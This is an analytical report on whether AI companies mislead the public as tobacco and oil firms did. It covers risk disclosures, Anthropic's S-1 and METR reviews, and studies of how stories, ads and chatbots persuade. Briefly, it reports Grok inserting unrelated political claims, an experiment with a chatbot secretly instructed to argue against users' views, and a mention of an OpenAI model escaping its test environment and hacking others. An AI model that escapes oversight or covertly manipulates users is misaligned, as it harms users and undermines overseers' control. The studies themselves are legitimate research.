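| **Building front groups** | The research committee that Hill & Knowlton ran | The American Council on Science and Health, which Stare co-founded and sugar companies helped fund | The Global Climate Coalition, though its members were public | — |
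| **Shifting responsibility to individuals** | The courtroom claim that smokers always knew | — | Talk of consumer "demand" | The campaign against "jaywalkers" |
| **Presenting a future as inevitable** | — | — | Shell's *Sky* scenario, with decades more oil and gas | Futurama's America of 1960 and Disney's atomic age |

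## How far does the comparison with those industries hold for AI?

AI companies and their backers have funded research, commissioned films and set up advocacy groups, much as tobacco, sugar and oil companies did. But the case against the older industries rested on differences between what they knew and what they told the public, rather than on those activities. Judge Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies for deceiving the public, and Supran and Oreskes faulted ExxonMobil for advertorials that contradicted its own research. The equivalent question for AI companies is whether they tell the public something different from what they know or tell others. Outsiders don't have the companies' full files, but they can compare public messages with some of what the companies write for investors, regulators and independent testers.

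### Risks in annual reports

Publicly traded American companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The report must list the most significant risks to the business, and the penalties for omitting one give executives more reason to be candid there than in an advertisement.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Two people then independently labelled each of 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology firms, and agreed 82% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the category. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new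 laws, and 8 about competition. It had 5 about harm to society, mostly cyberattacks, fraud and privacy. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of documents, collecting 539 from 200 companies (the world's 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900). A language model compared passages about AI with a list of 24 risks, and people checked the result for every company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it stated that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. By this lenient standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000.

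The same team had asked 272 experts how severe each risk was. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks the experts considered most severe than the others.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Among the experts' five most severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
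| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% | Yes |
| Misalignment, where AI acts against human goals | 2% | No |
| A race that puts speed before safety | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 2 acknowledged the risk of misalignment. The 13 include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that warn most about losing control of AI, because they had no publicly traded shares. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample fund the research group.

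Boilerplate, the generic legal language that companies reuse from year to year, limits both studies. Meta told investors there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", a risk disclosure that gives them almost no information. A company's lawyers may add such a sentence to prevent a lawsuit, whatever its engineers believe. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because a 10-K only has to cover risks to the company and its investors, which may exclude harms that fall mostly on other people. The studies show that large companies rarely put the gravest risks on record, but showing that a company knew more than it published would require its private documents.

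### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic is a better test because it has warned so often about catastrophe. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement called an S-1. In September, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk that its product might end civilisation. The full text came out in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz fears extinction from AI and may notice a muted passage more readily than an ordinary investor would.

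Anthropic's public warnings have been starker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, the Anthropic Institute warned that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors, and it wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing development. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as Anthropic telling investors that much the same process is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic has described self-improving AI as both a danger and a commercial necessity, though both descriptions could be accurate.

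Tobacco companies reassured the public and kept their worries private. Anthropic did nearly the reverse, alarming the public while being calmer with investors. If the calmer version misled anyone, it was investors, and securities law gives them a remedy that smokers in 1954 didn't have.

The filing also changed quickly. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects its progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution is a plausible reason. In early November, Anthropic amended the S-1 to add its third-quarter results. It also added text about AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*),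 now telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

### METR's review of the risk report

Between the first two of these amendments, on November 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR published its own findings about the pace of Anthropic's research. They bear on an assurance Anthropic gave in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

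METR had read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a doubt the public statement left out. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

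METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also said that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed that the company's own figures came within 2% of that threshold, or that Anthropic was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. Like ExxonMobil in Supran and Oreskes's research, Anthropic expressed more confidence in public than in private. The gap at Anthropic was much smaller, though. It lasted less than three months and concerned a disputed estimate, and it became public because Anthropic had given the private version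 to an outside reviewer. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead.

METR's own work is hard to check. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. That reason is sensible for someone who thinks AI is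 moving too fast, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

Other reviews give mixed evidence on how much control Anthropic keeps. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, readers learn of a veto right only from the reviews that a company allows to be published.

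Anthropic has also volunteered bad news about its products, and no cigarette company of the 1960s published anything similar. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also admitted that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

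### OpenAI and the European AI Act

Another way to look for a double message is to compare what a company says about regulation in general with what it asks officials to do about a particular bill. In May 2023, Sam Altman called for AI licensing before the US Senate, then toured the world with a similar message. The next month, *TIME* published a document, obtained through a freedom of information request, that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022.

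The officials were working on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The draft imposed its heaviest duties, including documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Whether general-purpose models belonged in that category was still undecided, and OpenAI argued that they did not. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote, but it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their developers a separate set of duties. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views.

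Altman could sincerely hold both positions. His licensing proposal covered only the most powerful models, and GPT-3 was already outdated. The document also contains no sign that OpenAI privately thought GPT-3 was dangerous, which would have made it resemble the Brown & Williamson files. But people who heard Altman ask for regulation couldn't have known that his company had recently asked for less of it in Brussels. By contrast, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 publicly a year later.

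### Employees who talk

The public learned about tobacco companies' private beliefs partly from people who had worked for them or their lawyers. OpenAI once made such disclosures very expensive for its former employees. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

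Altman apologised, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and said OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Whether or not Altman knew about the threat, former employees' silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

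A dispute in October 2026 followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

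The two accounts may overlap, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The question then is whether the rule was reasonable. Outsiders can't judge that without the messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation, neither of which is public. But even if OpenAI followed its rules exactly, its remaining researchers now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

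### Differences from tobacco and oil

Unlike cigarette executives, AI executives warn the public about their own products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's findings should have surprised nobody because people inside the laboratories had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information was grim. In September, Amodei had named AI that builds better AI as his first concern. This makes a hidden consensus like the one in the tobacco files unlikely at Anthropic. But a company can warn about future extinction and still be vague about how fast its research went last month. A record of warnings could also help a company in court, where tobacco companies later argued that smokers had always known the danger.

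A second difference is that the largest risks from AI are forecasts. By the 1950s scientists could count lung cancer deaths among smokers, and Exxon's researchers could base their projections on well-understood physics. Nobody has a comparable basis for calculating the chance of losing control of AI, and the experts who try disagree enormously. It is therefore hard to show that an executive who gave a low estimate privately knew it was too low. Deception is easier to prove about facts that a company can already measure, such as test results, accidents and the speed of its research.

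AI also has large benefits, which makes it more like oil than cigarettes. If cigarettes had disappeared in 1954, only the people who enjoyed or sold them would have lost much. Oil caused serious harm, but it also heated homes and moved food. DeepMind's AlphaFold has helped biologists all over the world, and an advertisement that praises such a tool may be entirely accurate, but it could still lead people to assume, wrongly, that a useful technology must also be safe.

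No court has opened an AI company's archive as courts did with tobacco companies. The evidence consists of a few leaks, official records and exhibits from lawsuits. Emails from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI are among the most revealing. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no, which matches his public warnings at the time. A later email fits less well with OpenAI's public image. In January 2016, weeks after the company had launched with a promise of openness, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

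A few emails can't establish what a company believes today. Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would let legislators read what METR had to leave out. Until something like that happens, the lack of damning documents is weak evidence that AI companies are honest, but it would be equally wrong to assume that such documents exist.

### Genetically modified crops

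Tobacco, sugar and oil are also a biased sample of industries. People study their campaigns because the products turned out to be harmful, and lawsuits over that harm made many of the companies' files public. A fair test has to include industries that campaigned just as hard for products that turned out to be safe.

Genetically modified crops are the best example. In 2012, biotechnology and food companies spent about $46 million to defeat a California ballot measure that would have required labels on food from these crops. The industry also ran a website where scientists answered the public's questions. Emails that the *New York Times* published in 2015 showed that a public relations firm had drafted some of the answers for a University of Florida scientist, who used them almost word for word. The emails also showed that the seed company Monsanto had given $25,000 to the scientist's outreach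 programme. On the other side, organic food companies had paid for the work of a prominent critic of the crops at Washington State University.

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released a review of more than 900 publications on genetically modified crops. The review committee also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people ate very little of it. The committee found that eating these crops posed no greater risk to health than eating conventional ones, but warned that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect. It also reported a finding unfavourable to the industry, that herbicide-resistant weeds were a major problem for farmers.

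Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the review did not disclose. But the European Commission had reached a conclusion similar to the committee's in 2010 after funding 130 research projects, and European governments were not eager to promote these crops. Although the industry used some of the same methods as the tobacco companies, its main claim about the food's safety still holds up.

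A reassurance campaign is weak evidence about whether a technology is dangerous, because companies want to sell it either way. Suppose people fear 1,000 technologies, of which 200 are dangerous, and companies run campaigns for 95% of the dangerous ones (190) and 90% of the safe ones (720). Of the 910 technologies with a campaign, 190 are dangerous, or about 21%, compared with 20% of all 1,000.

Private documents that contradict the campaign are far more informative. Suppose investigators find them for 30% of the dangerous technologies (60) and 3% of the safe ones (24). Then 60 of the 84 technologies with such documents are dangerous, or about 71%. The percentages are invented, but the result depends mainly on how much more often the evidence turns up when the danger is real. The same reasoning applies to warnings. A nonprofit whose donors pay it to warn about AI would probably do so whether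 the risk were large or small, so readers should change their estimate of the risk mostly because of the evidence in its warnings, as with Google's hopeful films.

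## Do sponsored stories and messages change what people and policymakers believe?

Experiments show that stories can shift people's beliefs, usually by a modest amount. But most participants had agreed to watch or read the story, whereas a sponsor has to find an audience first.

### How a story persuades

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) described it as a combination of mental imagery, emotion and focused attention, and introduced a questionnaire to measure it. One story in the study was about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 people, the more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story and the more they liked its sympathetic characters. In the second, with 69 people, highly absorbed readers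 found fewer passages that rang false. But readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, so these correlations don't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a story might persuade people who would resist an argument. First, entertainment attracts people who would avoid an open attempt to persuade them. Someone who would never read a Google blog post about AI might watch a Michael Keaton film. Second, absorbed viewers are less likely to think of counter-arguments. Third, viewers may identify with appealing characters and copy how they behave. The son in *Sweetwater*, who stays calm when he meets an AI version of his dead mother, could be such a character.

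### How large the effects are

Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled dozens of earlier comparisons in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*. They reported correlations, where 0 means that exposure to a story had no relationship with people's answers and 1 means a perfect relationship. Rahmani and colleagues pooled newer experiments on film, television and radio, with 24,380 participants in all, and reported standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* converts to standard deviations as follows:

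*effect = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)*

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, correlation | The same in standard deviations | Rahmani and colleagues, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The two analyses give roughly similar results, except on behaviour, where the older figure comes from only five comparisons with 978 people. Health stories seem to have weaker effects. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, an analysis of 25 studies, found a correlation of only 0.063, and printed stories had no significant effect.

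Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field result was too uncertain to rule out zero. Effects measured after more than a day (0.20) were not much smaller than immediate ones (0.27), but the two figures come from different studies. Almost every study that followed the same people over time found that the effect faded.

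They also found that stories commissioned to change minds worked about as well as ordinary entertainment (0.23 and 0.24), so a sponsor's brief doesn't seem to stop a story from persuading people. However, most of those sponsors were charities, researchers or governments rather than companies. Stories were not significantly more persuasive than plain messages with the same content, although only 14 comparisons tested this. A film's main advantage may therefore be that people choose to watch it.

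Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured whether a story changes how important people think an issue is, and the results were inconclusive. This is a serious gap for AI, which few voters treat as a top issue.

### From one viewer to a whole country

How much a film shifts public opinion depends heavily on how many people see it. Suppose adults are split 50–50 on whether AI is safe, and a hopeful film has the effect on beliefs that Braddock and Dillard found. Their correlation of 0.17 equals about 0.35 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, moving every viewer by that much would turn a 50–50 split among viewers into about 64–36.

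Now suppose 2% of American adults, about five million people, see the film. Opinion in the whole population would change by 0.02 × 14, or about 0.3 percentage points, before any fading. With the smaller effect from field experiments, viewers would split about 54–46 and the population would move by less than 0.1 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, couldn't detect either change.

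Even at the laboratory rate, nearly every adult would have to watch the film to match the 14-point rise in concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023. The calculation leaves out people who only hear about the film from friends or the news, and it assumes each viewer watches only once. A sponsor that reached the same people every week might shift opinion more, and a change of 0.3 points could still decide a very close election.

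### Films outside the laboratory

*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which global warming brings on a sudden ice age, reached far more people than any film Google has commissioned. Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, surveyed a national sample of Americans a few weeks after the film's release. About 10% of adults had seen it. Of these, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not seen it.

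People who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as age and politics, but those adjustments can't account for every difference between viewers and non-viewers. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern among all adults by only about 1.1 points.

The evidence on smoking in films is stronger. Madeline Dalton and colleagues followed 2,603 children in New England, aged 10 to 14, who had never smoked. They counted the smoking scenes in 601 popular films and asked each child which of 50 randomly chosen titles they had seen. Over the next one to two years, 17% of the children who had seen the most smoking tried it, compared with 3% of those who had seen the least. After the researchers adjusted for other influences, such as whether friends and parents smoked, the most-exposed children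 were still 2.7 times as likely to start.

Critics replied that films with a lot of smoking also tend to have sex and violence, and that children whose parents let them watch such films may differ in ways that questionnaires miss. In 2012 the US Surgeon General nevertheless concluded, after reviewing many studies, that smoking in films causes young people to start. The children studied had seen smoking in dozens of films, often by characters they admired, and they could copy it. A few short films about AI aren't comparable. The decades of films about murderous machines that Google and XPRIZE complain about are a closer parallel.

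In a study published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked before answering questions about the weapons, which reminded them of the films and series, and half were asked afterwards. Young and Carpenter reported on the political science site Good Authority that neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" made people in general more hostile to the weapons. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. But people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch, so those who watched a lot may have opposed the weapons for other reasons.

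A story can also change less obvious beliefs. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with dystopian fiction. They expected it might reduce people's trust in politics, but found no evidence of this. Instead, the fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. A sponsor that replaces dystopian films with hopeful ones might therefore also change this willingness, which polls about AI don't measure.

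### Experiments with messages about AI

A short message about AI does little to change support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed people one sentence for or against AI, sometimes with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% without any message, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

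Whole articles have larger effects, and alarming ones seem to have the largest. In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a brief definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. The risks were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and medical errors. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas by 0.40 points, while the alarming one lowered them by 0.80. The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful one didn't lower it.

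If real campaigns work the same way, reassurance may improve AI's image without reducing the demand for rules, even though much of the industry's political money is meant to reduce that demand. But no participant in the experiment read both articles, and they all answered the questions immediately afterwards, whereas people ordinarily hear both sides and have time to forget.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of a much larger amount of alarming text. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and used comprehension tests to make sure they read it. Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though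 that was close to the packet's main subject.

This part of the study had no control group. It compared the same people's answers before and after they read three warnings, and by the second set of questions about AI they could easily have guessed which answers the researchers expected. The main part was a controlled comparison in which 718 people read descriptions of AI that either did or did not make it sound human. The wording made little or no difference to their answers, including whether they blamed harm on the AI, its developer or its user. This counts against the idea that describing AI as a mind shifts blame away from companies, at least after a single reading.

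A live talk and discussion at Harvard University produced a bigger change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, in a survey of attendees, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI if development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the attendees were very different from the public, since their median estimate started at 50% and they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

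For campaigners, getting people to act is a different problem from changing their estimate of the risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose authors work for campaign and policy groups, suggests three reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilise people: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations come mostly from general psychology, and the groups have a stake in finding a message that works.

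In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages moment by moment as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophe. A focus group can show which words people like, but without random assignment it can't show whether they changed anyone's views.

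### Labels and hidden sponsors

Readers rarely recognise native advertising, even when it has a label. In experiments that Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans published in 2016, only 17 of 242 people who read a sponsored article on a news page realised it was an advertisement. Labels with plain words such as "advertising" worked much better than those with vague ones such as "brand voice". A label in the middle of the article also worked better than one at the top, which readers tended to skip. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later tested 738 American adults, and fewer than one in ten recognised the advertisement.

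Readers who recognise an advertisement generally trust it less and think less of the publisher. A label can therefore reduce persuasion, but only among people who notice it. If 8% of readers recognise a sponsored article about AI as advertising and all of them dismiss it, the article still has its full effect on the other 92%.

Labels also differ in what they disclose. In one experiment with 1,601 Americans, AI-written policy messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Information about donors seems to matter more. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that election attack ads from unfamiliar groups were more effective than the same ads from a candidate, but that this advantage disappeared when viewers learned about the groups' donors.

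That finding is the most relevant one for dark-money groups such as Build American AI, because a "paid partnership" label doesn't name the donors.

### A chatbot that argued in secret

AI companies can also reach the public in a way tobacco companies couldn't, because millions of people talk to their chatbots every day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. A company could try to insert claims into its chatbot's answers more subtly than this.

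In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test how well covert persuasion works. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

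Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

After five weeks, only a third of the secret version's users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the secret version's users never had such a conversation. If the chatbot had no effect on them, its average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the difference. A passing remark may also be less persuasive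 than a whole argument.

These results apply only partly to films and advertisements. An advertiser chooses the subject, while a chatbot has to wait for its user to raise a suitable one. The study also compared hidden and open persuasion, not hidden and open sponsorship. An influencer who argues that America must beat China is persuading openly, even if nobody knows who paid. Such a video may be more like the open conversation, except that viewers can scroll past it, whereas the researchers paid participants to take part.

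The researchers measured the open conversation's effect only immediately afterward, so it may also have faded. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of warnings about AI, paid for this research. The main finding makes one danger from AI look smaller, so the funder's concerns don't seem to have determined the result.

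### Legislators and officials

A sponsor may be able to change a law by persuading a few dozen legislators rather than five million people. Researchers know much less about how sponsored messages affect policymakers than about how they affect the public, partly because officials rarely answer surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, support for regulating AI among Republican officials rose to a majority. ChatGPT came out in that period, along with many warnings and a great deal of advertising, so the surveys can't show what caused the change.

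For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven mentioned influence through the media. The experts worried most that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

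These interviews are good evidence about which methods to look for, but the number of experts who mention a method doesn't measure how well it works. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go further and argue that AI companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law. Showing that would take evidence that the companies tried to influence officials and that officials acted differently as a result.

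Two field experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others did neither. Stories increased legislators' engagement, such as clicks on links, by about as much as expert information did. This engagement is a step towards getting a subject onto the agenda, though it is still far from a vote.

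The other experiment, reported by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, tested whether campaign donations increase access to Congress. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, senior staff and members of Congress were more than three times as likely to meet them. Campaign donations thus seem to help people get meetings, though the experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

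The industry has had mixed results on AI bills. Parts of it wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposed ban after state officials from both parties objected. Lobbying may have had more success in changing the details of bills. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and after the governor negotiated changes, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. The governor also wanted the law to resemble California's, so lobbying may not explain the whole reduction.

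Agenda-setting is even harder to detect because the issue may never come to a vote. For example, if officials never consider limiting how powerful AI models may become, opponents of a limit don't need to lobby against it.

### Polls without a comparison group

Americans remained suspicious of AI throughout the industry's campaigns, but this doesn't show that the campaigns failed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, three months after Leading the Future announced its $10 million campaign. Voters still preferred safety rules when asked to weigh them against America's lead over China. The poll can't rule out that opposition to AI might have been even stronger without the campaign. The public's distrust also doesn't show that warnings about AI worked, since layoffs, electricity bills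 and bad experiences with chatbots could have produced it anyway.

Comparing Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Build American AI ran its campaign, with similar states where it didn't would help to show the campaign's effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that opposition to data centres rose from 50% to 60% in the campaign states and from 50% to 65% in the others. If opposition would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, the campaign left it five points lower than it would have been. If opposition in the other states had risen only to 55%, the same comparison would suggest that the campaign increased opposition.

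States without the campaign are an imperfect comparison, because sponsors choose where to advertise. They may pick places where opposition is growing fastest, which would make a successful campaign look ineffective. Random assignment solves this problem, and at least one political campaign has agreed to it. In 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let political scientists randomize when and where about $2 million of his early advertising would run. Alan Gerber and colleagues interviewed voters every day and found that the advertisements raised Perry's support substantially, but most of the gain was gone about a week later.

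## How can legitimate public engagement be told apart from narrative capture?

A campaign's fairness is separate from its effect on public opinion, since an open debate may change many minds and a deceptive website may change none. Critics of AI companies often call unfair influence "capture", a term from the study of regulation, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

### From regulatory capture to narrative capture

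In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their benefit. For example, a profession may gain from a licensing requirement that keeps newcomers out, even if lawmakers said it would protect customers.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think that many scholars accepted this idea too readily. They define regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore describe the public interest in a way that critics could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the change.

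Some famous evidence does not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction of what the commission would do, made by one man with a stake in the outcome.

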